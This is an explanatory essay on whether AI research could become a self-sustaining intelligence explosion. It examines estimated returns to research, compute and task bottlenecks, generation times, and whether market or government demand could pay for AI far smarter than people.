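Papers use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent on A, while Forethought uses it for the return to research. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values mean different things. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and with a return of 1.2 it takes 11 percent less time. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, whereas with an exponent of 3 it would take 25 percent as long.

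Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek also extend the theory to several technologies that help improve one another. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips speeds up progress in that technology by 0.6 percent and in the other by 0.5 percent. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, which is enough to sustain an acceleration. Estimates for software alone may therefore understate the chance of an explosion that also involves chips, though chips take longer to improve because manufacturers have to build new factories.

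### Estimates of the return to research

Before AI automates research, researchers can estimate the return by comparing how fast efficiency and human research effort have grown. Most of the estimates Forethought uses come from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Forethought itself made the estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Estimated return |
|---|---|
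| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in the use of data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they are rough. The 90 percent range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the field that Forethought considers most relevant could be on either side of the threshold. The study measured research effort by the number of researchers, which leaves out changes in their quality. It also measured how much compute developers need to train a system, whereas the loop in the growth equation depends on how much they need to run one.

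The figure for algorithms in general is even weaker. Forethought divided the typical yearly improvement of 28 percent by the roughly 7 percent yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but most of those programmers and graduates never worked on improving algorithms.

Forethought then raises the estimates by up to a factor of two for improvements that developers make after training, such as better prompts and tools, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. Forethought lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had rapidly growing computing power and the automated researchers in its scenario would not. These adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could move an estimate across the threshold.

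Progress could be fast at first whatever the return. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. A company with enough computing power to train a leading model could also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. It suggested that efficiency might double every month or two if those copies could do all the research. But the first such systems might be slow. If they needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

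Suppose the first doubling after full automation took 30 days. With a return of 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With a return of 0.7, they would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total gain of 32-fold in ten months before progress became much slower. Forethought considers that gain roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined. The first year could therefore be very eventful even if progress eventually petered out.

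### Work that AI cannot speed up

The growth equation treats research as a single activity that more labour speeds up. If some of the work is hard to speed up, it limits how much faster research as a whole can get. Thorstad explains this with an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster but the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The table applies this argument to research.

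| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if AI does it 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once AI does nine-tenths of the work quickly, making it another hundred times faster less than doubles the overall speed. From then on, progress depends on whether AI can take over the remaining tenth. Thorstad expects some bottlenecks to remain, especially in hardware, which requires mines, factories and power stations. His argument counts against unlimited acceleration, but a limit of ten or a hundred times today's speed would still allow a large acceleration.

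The system that researchers are trying to improve can also have bottlenecks. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve the other process. Some parts of a system also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs calculations at 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed, for example, can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

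The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other work, and 10 percent for the final training runs of its products. If researchers already wait for chips, hiring more researchers may achieve little.

The same history of progress can imply a return to AI labour well above the threshold or well below it, depending on how much of the progress computing power explains. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubles and computing power grows 3.3-fold, rates close to those that Cunningham and colleagues report. If researchers account for all the progress, the return to research is about 1.6. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, total research effort grows about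 2.6-fold a year, and the return falls to 1.2. With computing power fixed, however, doubling labour raises total effort by only about 41 percent, so AI labour alone would have an effective return of about 0.6.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, as Forethought points out. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments that once needed a data centre. In the example, if the compute needed for useful experiments fell in proportion to efficiency gains, the effective return would rise from 0.6 back to 1.2. So the result depends on whether researchers can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size or need ever larger ones as the best models grow.

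Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Forethought says that automated researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear. But in the past, every increase in computing power let researchers look for easy improvements at a scale nobody had tried before. If computing power were fixed, that source of easy improvements would run out.

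Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive and suggest a direct test, in which laboratories would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but laboratories could vary the amount of AI labour instead. They could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

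Computing power may be needed to use new algorithms as well as to find them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality counts only up to the level of computing power. With computing power at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further has no effect unless computing power also grows. The evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scales is consistent with this case. It is also consistent with a more hopeful explanation, that developers found algorithms for large systems because they expected to build large systems. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

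### A calculation with data from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data in September 2026 to estimate whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

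They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appeared to be tripling each year. They set the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, the elasticity based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They have almost no direct evidence for the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would need to be for progress to become self-sustaining. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would need to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

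A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Since the return to research is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so reaching the threshold requires research productivity to roughly double over those 4.5 points, a gain of about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

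Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing February 2025 with April 2026. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. At this rate, with human labour and computing power fixed, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35 percent longer than the last.

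Several of the inputs are weak, and their errors go in different directions. The fourfold gain comes from people judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. In another survey, by METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of only 2 to 4 percent per point. The staff survey also appeared in the report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points don't match exactly. Research also speeds up less than the staff do if they still have to wait for experiments.

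But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. The table shows how the threshold changes with the assumed growth rates.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
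|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 32% |

The top row is the authors' own calculation. The second row uses another published estimate, tenfold growth in efficiency, which counts improvements at every stage of development. At that rate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough. The bottom row is hypothetical, but research effort may well have grown more than threefold in 2026 as laboratories put more computing power into AI researchers.

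Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. The data support this conclusion only loosely, because the gap between 9 and 15 percent is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. They also mention a cruder method, which multiplies AI's share of research spending by a 2023 estimate of the value of improving AI workers relative to adding more of them. By that method, AI would have to account for at least half of a laboratory's research spending before progress became self-sustaining.

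### What the laboratories report

The laboratories have published several other figures on automated research. Cunningham and colleagues cite these:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research by people and by Claude, models from 2025 did better than people half the time. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time.
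- Reports by Anthropic and OpenAI showed models generally beating people at optimisation problems for which the people had between 8 and 40 hours, but often failing at complex debugging.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI may write longer programs or try more ideas that fail. Even if eight times as much code meant eight times as much research, the gain would be about 14 percent for each of the 16 points, roughly at the threshold. OpenAI also announced a hundredfold increase in the share of its research computing used for coding by AI, but this measures computing used rather than results. The increase suggests that researchers find the tools much more useful than before, but the share could have grown from 0.1 to 10 percent just as well as from 0.5 to 50 percent.

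The comparison of research decisions is more informative, because critics often say that judging what to try next is the part of research AI can't do. A model that decides better than people 64 percent of the time can do at least some of this. But the figure doesn't show how much better the model's decisions were, or whether the comparison covered the decisions that matter most, such as which line of research to pursue.

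The test results fit the worry about bottlenecks. AI does best on tasks where a computer can score each attempt within minutes, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that many people have seen AI systems make quick gains on such problems and then reach diminishing returns. If this is typical, AI could greatly speed up one part of research and still leave the overall pace dependent on the rest.

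Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could come true without any lasting acceleration, because each improvement could still take longer than the last even if AI did all the research.

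### The time each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It ranges from seconds, when an AI rewrites its own instructions and tools, to months for training a new model and decades for inventing a new way to make chips.

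If every generation of AI takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. Even in theory, growth can reach infinity in a limited time only if generations get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time, and their gains add up to an unlimited total.

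Suppose each round doubles capability and takes half as long as the one before, so that the rounds take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on. Capability then becomes infinite after a year. If no round can be shorter than one month, there are four rounds in roughly the first year and twelve in every year after that. Capability then grows exponentially, about 4,000-fold a year, but remains finite.

Forethought thinks better algorithms could make the rounds shorter. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut the next training run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more powerful. Ord agrees that rounds could get much shorter but expects each kind to reach a minimum length. The shortest rounds change only a small part of the system, so he thinks their gains would soon run out unless the slower rounds improved the model itself.

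He considers it plausible that growth starts out exponential, at the speed of human researchers, and accelerates while automation shortens the rounds. It would then become exponential again at a much higher speed, once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off as capability approaches a ceiling. Measurements during the acceleration could look like the start of growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. If capability rose by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential. But even if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at any given time.

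For the same reason, the 9 percent estimate by Cunningham and colleagues can't show how the process will end. Thorstad criticises Chalmers for generalising from one moment in the history of computing, and a measurement from 2025 and 2026 has the same limitation, whichever side it supports. Cunningham and colleagues accept that an acceleration could be temporary, because each of the three numbers in their condition can change as AI improves.

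Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. He also warns that growth towards infinity is not the only danger. If automation made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

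## Who would pay for an AI much smarter than people

Each new generation of AI needs money for chips, electricity and staff. According to one objection to an intelligence explosion, this money will run out because few buyers need a system much smarter than a person. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most paid work lies within human competence.
2. On such work, a system much smarter than people does only slightly better than one about as capable as people.
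3. Buyers will therefore pay only slightly more for the smarter system.
4. The smarter system costs far more to develop.
5. Its extra sales therefore can't repay its cost, and nobody will build it.

Payroll is a good example for the objection, because a smarter program can't improve on one that already gets every payslip right. But line 1 describes jobs that employers created around what people can do, so it would be true even if harder work were very valuable. Before AlphaFold, no laboratory employed anyone to predict protein shapes by the million, because nobody could have done the job.

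### Whether work has a maximum difficulty

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They split human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each task. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially over time.

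The value of raising the level further depends on how the tasks are distributed. Human tasks might have a maximum complexity, since the brain's computing power is finite, or there might be a long tail of ever harder tasks. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each doubling of the level automates a tenth of all tasks if there is a maximum, and a tenth of the remaining tasks if there isn't.

| Doublings of the level machines can handle | Tasks automated, with a maximum | Tasks automated, without a maximum |
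|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% |
| 11 | 100% | 69% |
| 20 | 100% | 88% |

If there is a maximum, the objection is right that the eleventh doubling is worth nothing to employers. Otherwise, that doubling automates another 3.5 percent of all work, and each later doubling automates some of what remains.

Demand for smarter systems can also end before machines reach the maximum. Suppose an economy's machines can do three times as much work as all its workers. Once machines can do 75 percent of tasks, every machine is busy. In the model, raising the share to 80 percent then adds no output without more machines, because displaced workers have moved into the remaining tasks and cost no more than machines do. Employers would then pay for more machines but not for smarter ones.

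The model includes only tasks that people can perform, so the version with a maximum assumes that tasks beyond human ability have no market. Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions are less favourable to the objection. In one, machines also contribute to innovation, which raises the returns to labour and capital, and output can take off. In the other, workers differ in skill, and a shrinking group of superstars earns ever higher wages while most workers' labour loses value, so employers pay more and more for whatever ability machines still lack.

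Even with a maximum, developers could have a lot of money to reinvest. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the economy grows up to about ten times as fast as usual when machines take over all human work within 5 to 20 years.

### Where an expert's time is worth most

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask which questions an organisation should give to its best minds. They arrange questions along a line with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, which works for nearby questions but fails for distant ones. Geniuses can answer any question, but the effort rises with the square of the question's distance from the known answer.

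A perfect answer that takes no effort is worth 1. At distance d, a routine worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q, which reaches zero at distance q. A genius's answer is worth 1 − ηd², where η measures how hard new knowledge is to produce. The table sets q at 0.25 and η at 2.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Gain from using the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
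| 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A scarce genius is most valuable on questions just beyond routine knowledge, such as what is wrong with a patient whose symptoms don't fit the standard diagnoses. Routine workers do nearly as well on easier questions, and on harder ones the effort required offsets more of the answer's value.

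Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are somewhat less efficient than human ones. Human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is largest. In the long run AI also replaces routine workers, unless it is very inefficient.

The same formulas give the value of making the machines even smarter. If questions are spread evenly out to a distance of 0.5, routine workers alone produce an average value of 0.25 per question. The first AI geniuses, with an η of 3, raise the average to 0.75. Machines three times as efficient raise it only to 0.92, and no machine could raise it above 1. The first AI geniuses therefore provide two-thirds of the possible gain over routine workers alone.

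How strongly this supports the objection depends on where the line of questions ends. At a distance of 1, the first machines would need 3 units of effort to produce an answer worth 1, so nobody would ask them. A machine with an η of 0.25 could answer the same question at a profit of 0.75. If valuable questions lie that far out, much smarter machines would open a market that the first ones couldn't serve.

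Organisations may also be slow to find uses for AI much smarter than people. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Agrawal and Gans expect genius-level AI to need pilots, audits and experiments, because a solution that is persuasive on paper may fail in production. He writes that the supply of such AI may overwhelm demand in the short run.

### Why a small advantage can be worth a lot

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why slightly better performers can earn far more than their rivals. Several mediocre performances don't add up to a great one, and a recording lets one singer serve any number of listeners at almost no extra cost.

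Suppose a million listeners value the best singer's recording at $10 and the second best's at $9.90. If the second singer gives recordings away, the best can still charge 10 cents and earn $100,000, while the second earns nothing. The winner's income is the small difference in value multiplied by the size of the market. Similarly, if an AI were worth $1,000 a year more to each of 100 million workers than the best free alternative, it could bring in $100 billion a year. For a worker who produces $100,000 a year, $1,000 is an improvement of only 1 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the profit from AI, because running a model costs money every time, whereas copying a recording costs almost nothing.

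Small differences in accuracy also compound over long tasks. A ten-step job succeeds 90 percent of the time at 99 percent accuracy per step, but only 60 percent of the time at 95 percent, so the more accurate system completes about 50 percent more jobs.

How much a buyer will pay for the difference depends on who can spot the mistakes:

- If the buyer can check every step, the weaker system can simply repeat the steps it gets wrong. It needs only 4 percent more attempts than the better one.
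- If the buyer can check only the final result, the weaker system has to start again after each failure and needs 51 percent more attempts. It is still the better choice at a tenth of the price.
- If mistakes stay hidden until a bridge fails or a patient falls ill, a low price may not make up for them.

Line 2 of the objection is therefore weakest for long jobs whose results are hard to check. But buyers who can't check the work also can't easily tell which system does it better, so a developer may struggle to charge more for a system that really is better.

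### One smarter system or many copies of a cheaper one

A buyer who needs more work done can run more copies of an existing system instead of buying a smarter one. Cunningham and colleagues model this choice by setting effective AI labour equal to the number of copies multiplied by e^(γ × ECI), where ECI is the system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They cite research that implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so a one-point gain on the index adds as much effective labour as running 16 to 35 percent more copies.

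| Gain in ECI points | Equivalent increase in copies, low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 times | 1.35 times |
| 5 | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 15 | 9.5 times | 90 times |
| 30 | 90 times | 8,100 times |

The range comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which estimated that developers could use a tenth as much computing power in training and get the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much on each task. Ten times the computing power in training adds about 15 points to the index, so 15 points are worth 10 to 100 times the running costs.

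This is a weak basis for a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the figure comes from dividing one study's result by another's, and that the two studies used different tasks and generations of models. The work on the trade-off also predates today's reasoning models, and it measures how much more computing power one system needs for a task, which may differ from the value of many copies working side by side. Over 30 points, the low and high estimates differ by a factor of 90.

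A later comparison falls within the range. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares how many tokens models write to answer 70 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000, or 14 times as many. Compounded over 15 points, that is about 19 percent per point. Smaller models usually use less compute per token, so the difference in cost was probably smaller.

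Developers have a reason to prefer the smarter system even when the two options produce the same amount, because they pay for training once but pay for running the system every time they use it. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives the example of a model that uses equal amounts of computing power for training and for running. Doubling the number of copies doubles the output, and so does doubling the training compute, because each copy becomes more efficient. If the two effects multiply, doing both gives four times the output for twice the total computing power. Developers can trade training compute against more copies only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, beyond which shifting more compute to either one brings diminishing returns.

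The capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 data insight in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, running 4.6 times as many copies is worth as much as a gain of 5 to 10 points on the index. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so if the formula is roughly right, recent gains in quality have probably been worth more than the gains in quantity.

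### Ordinary work or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that developers will earn more from models that do ordinary office work than from "Nobel Laureate"-level models that help a few researchers. American labour productivity has grown about 1.9 percent a year since 1988. They attribute about a fifth of this growth (0.4 percentage points) to research and development (R&D). Around half came from more and better equipment, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

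The market for ordinary labour is also about 20 times as large as the market for research labour, according to Erdil and Barnett. They estimate that 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.6 percent, about five times the effect of 1 percent more R&D. Companies also capture only part of the value of their discoveries, while competitors and the public get the rest for free.

They think research is harder to automate than it looks. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six require abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others involve handling tissue samples, operating equipment or directing long studies. A system able to do all of this could also do most other jobs, so developers could sell it for those jobs first.

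Erdil and Barnett don't claim that AI will stop at the human level. In the LessWrong comments on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of them expects it to match or surpass people in virtually every domain in the long run.

The post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* gives several reasons why research might come first anyway. The first systems able to replace remote workers may be expensive to run, in which case companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are among the best-paid workers. Greater ability also seems to make more difference in research than in most jobs. And research depends mainly on the best ideas, so a system that is often wrong but occasionally brilliant could be useful there long before it is reliable enough for surgery. The post's author admits to having thought about the question less than Erdil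 and Barnett have.

The demand objection depends less on which market is larger than on whether either is large enough to pay for a much smarter AI. Erdil and Barnett put private R&D spending in the United States at about $1 trillion a year. A tenth of that, $100 billion, is small beside the national wage bill but enough to pay for a very expensive AI system. A tenth would still be a large share to spend on AI, because much of the R&D budget goes to equipment and trials that a smarter system wouldn't replace.

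### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer spends $100 billion on a much smarter system and keeps half of each dollar of sales after paying to run it. If the system stays on sale for two years, it needs $200 billion of sales to break even, or $100 billion a year. These must be extra sales, because customers who switch from the developer's older model and pay the same amount add no revenue to cover the new system's cost.

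| Time on sale | Extra sales needed per year at a 30% margin | At a 50% margin | At a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $667 billion | $400 billion | $286 billion |
| 1 year | $333 billion | $200 billion | $143 billion |
| 2 years | $167 billion | $100 billion | $71 billion |
| 4 years | $83 billion | $50 billion | $36 billion |

American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or roughly $280 billion in total, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank. The required extra $100 billion would be more than a third of that total, but firms already expected to increase their annual spending by about $96 billion from 2025 to 2026. These figures cover everything firms count as AI spending, only part of which reaches the developers of leading models.

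The price per employee depends on how many employees do work hard enough to benefit from the extra intelligence. Spread over all private employees in the United States, $100 billion is about $740 each. If only one in a hundred would benefit, it is about $74,000 each. An employer might pay that to double the output of a researcher who costs $300,000 a year, but not to raise it by 5 percent.

A smarter system could also pay for itself by doing existing work more cheaply. If it is 15 points better and costs the same to run, each copy replaces about 10 to 90 copies of the old one, which cuts running costs by 90 to 99 percent. To save $50 billion a year that way, its owner would have to be spending $51 billion to $56 billion a year to run the old system. A developer spending less than that would need new kinds of work to make up the difference.

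### What buyers of language models pay for

The best market data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of language models from different companies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines these data with usage figures from Microsoft's cloud service. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to AI models.

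Their findings are mixed. The price of capability that was state of the art in 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price paid per token has stayed roughly constant because buyers moved to better models as prices fell. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they handle less than 30 percent of tokens.

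But most AI use involves models well below the frontier. Programmers choose models close to the best available, while people who want translation or role-play mostly choose much weaker ones. When all tokens are ranked by the capability of the model that handled them, even the model at the 90th percentile falls well short of the best. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses, the gains from frontier models do not seem to justify their higher prices.

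*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Typical buyers are therefore moving to more capable models, though they remain behind the frontier.

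Estimates of how buyers respond to price vary widely. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that offer the same model at different prices and found an elasticity just above 1, so a 10 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 percent and leaves total spending almost unchanged. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. That study compares different models, though, and better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. In its data, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but users sent it slightly more work.

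New models don't always bring extra sales. Fradkin's earlier study, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that buyers adopted improved models within a few weeks. Some releases expanded the market, while others mainly replaced existing models. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic's Sonnet models took most of their demand from earlier Sonnet models. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 succeeded without immediately reducing demand for other models.

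Two years of sales also looks optimistic for a model that people buy because it is the best. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually keeps its place for only a few months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with far less computing power stay close behind the leaders by using it more efficiently. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* notes that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by about 90 percent in 16 months. Its model predicts that buyers with valuable uses will stay with premium models, while others will switch to cheap open ones and force developers to cut mid-range prices.

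OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Many build programming tools or role-playing characters, and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT or similar products directly. All the models in these studies were also much less capable than the system the objection is about, so the studies can't show what buyers would pay for abilities no one has yet offered.

### Revenue, capital spending and reported gains

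AI laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The latest figures are less reliable. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and news reports six weeks earlier had put the figure at just over $40 billion. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cites one source. Both headline figures are annual rates based on recent sales, so they exceed what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year.

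If both figures are right, the two companies together sell more than the $100 billion a year in the break-even example. But this total covers all their models and products, and it doesn't measure profit.

Capital spending is larger still. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the four companies plan to spend 77 percent more than the year before. If equipment worth $725 billion lasted five years and earned a 50 percent margin, it would need $290 billion of sales a year to pay for itself, about as much as all American firms expected to spend on AI in 2026. The companies also sell to consumers and to other countries, and they use some of the equipment for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services.

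Buyers report few gains so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of firms use AI but that executives had seen little effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. Nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives surveyed reported no effect, according to Cunningham and colleagues. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

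That would justify a good deal of spending. For a worker who produces $100,000 a year, 1.4 percent is $1,400. This is less than firms expected to spend per employee in 2026 but almost twice the $740 in the break-even example. The survey measures what executives notice, and *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* warns that different ways of measuring AI use can lead to different conclusions about its effects.

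Users may also get much more value from AI than they pay for. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used online experiments to measure how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots. Users' total benefit, minus what they paid, substantially exceeded the companies' revenue. So a smarter system might be very valuable to the public and still lose money if competition keeps its price low.

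### Buyers outside ordinary markets

A laboratory can benefit from a smarter model without selling access to it. If the laboratory spends $50 billion a year on research and the model makes that research 50 percent more productive, the gain is worth $25 billion of extra research a year. At that rate, the model would repay a cost of $100 billion in four years, or sooner if the laboratory also sold access to it. However, the gain brings in money only if the improved research leads to something that customers or investors will pay for.

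In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which improve AI further. If buyers had no use for extra capability, this loop would stop, which would slow an intelligence explosion. AI systems could still improve their own algorithms on the chips a laboratory already owned, and whether that led to a self-sustaining acceleration would depend on the same condition as before.

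Governments also buy things that will never make a profit, such as the Apollo programme, which cost the United States about $26 billion at the time, or more than $150 billion at today's prices. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* predicts that competition between countries will push governments to automate research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons before they worry about consumers. A state in such a contest wants to be ahead of its rivals, so it may value a system slightly better than theirs far more than the system's usefulness in ordinary work would suggest. The post gives no figures for what governments would pay.

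Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors currently finance most of the laboratories' spending, and that the laboratories' budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. The stock market offers some evidence about what investors base those expectations on. In *AI Premium*, Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026) find that the premium they attribute to AI depends on use by experienced users and on long prompts, but not on casual use or the use of open models. Investors thus seem to care most about demanding work, where a smarter system has the best chance of earning a higher price.

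Investors can rationally pay for a system that will probably lose money. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that a $100 billion system will earn $2 trillion, and a 90 percent chance that it will earn nothing. The expected return is $200 billion, twice the cost. Epoch AI judges in *AI in 2030* that investment in AI can keep growing exponentially until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not. If investors in the example lowered their estimate of the chance of success from 10 to 4 percent, the expected return would fall to $80 billion and they would stop paying, even if the technology kept improving as fast as before.
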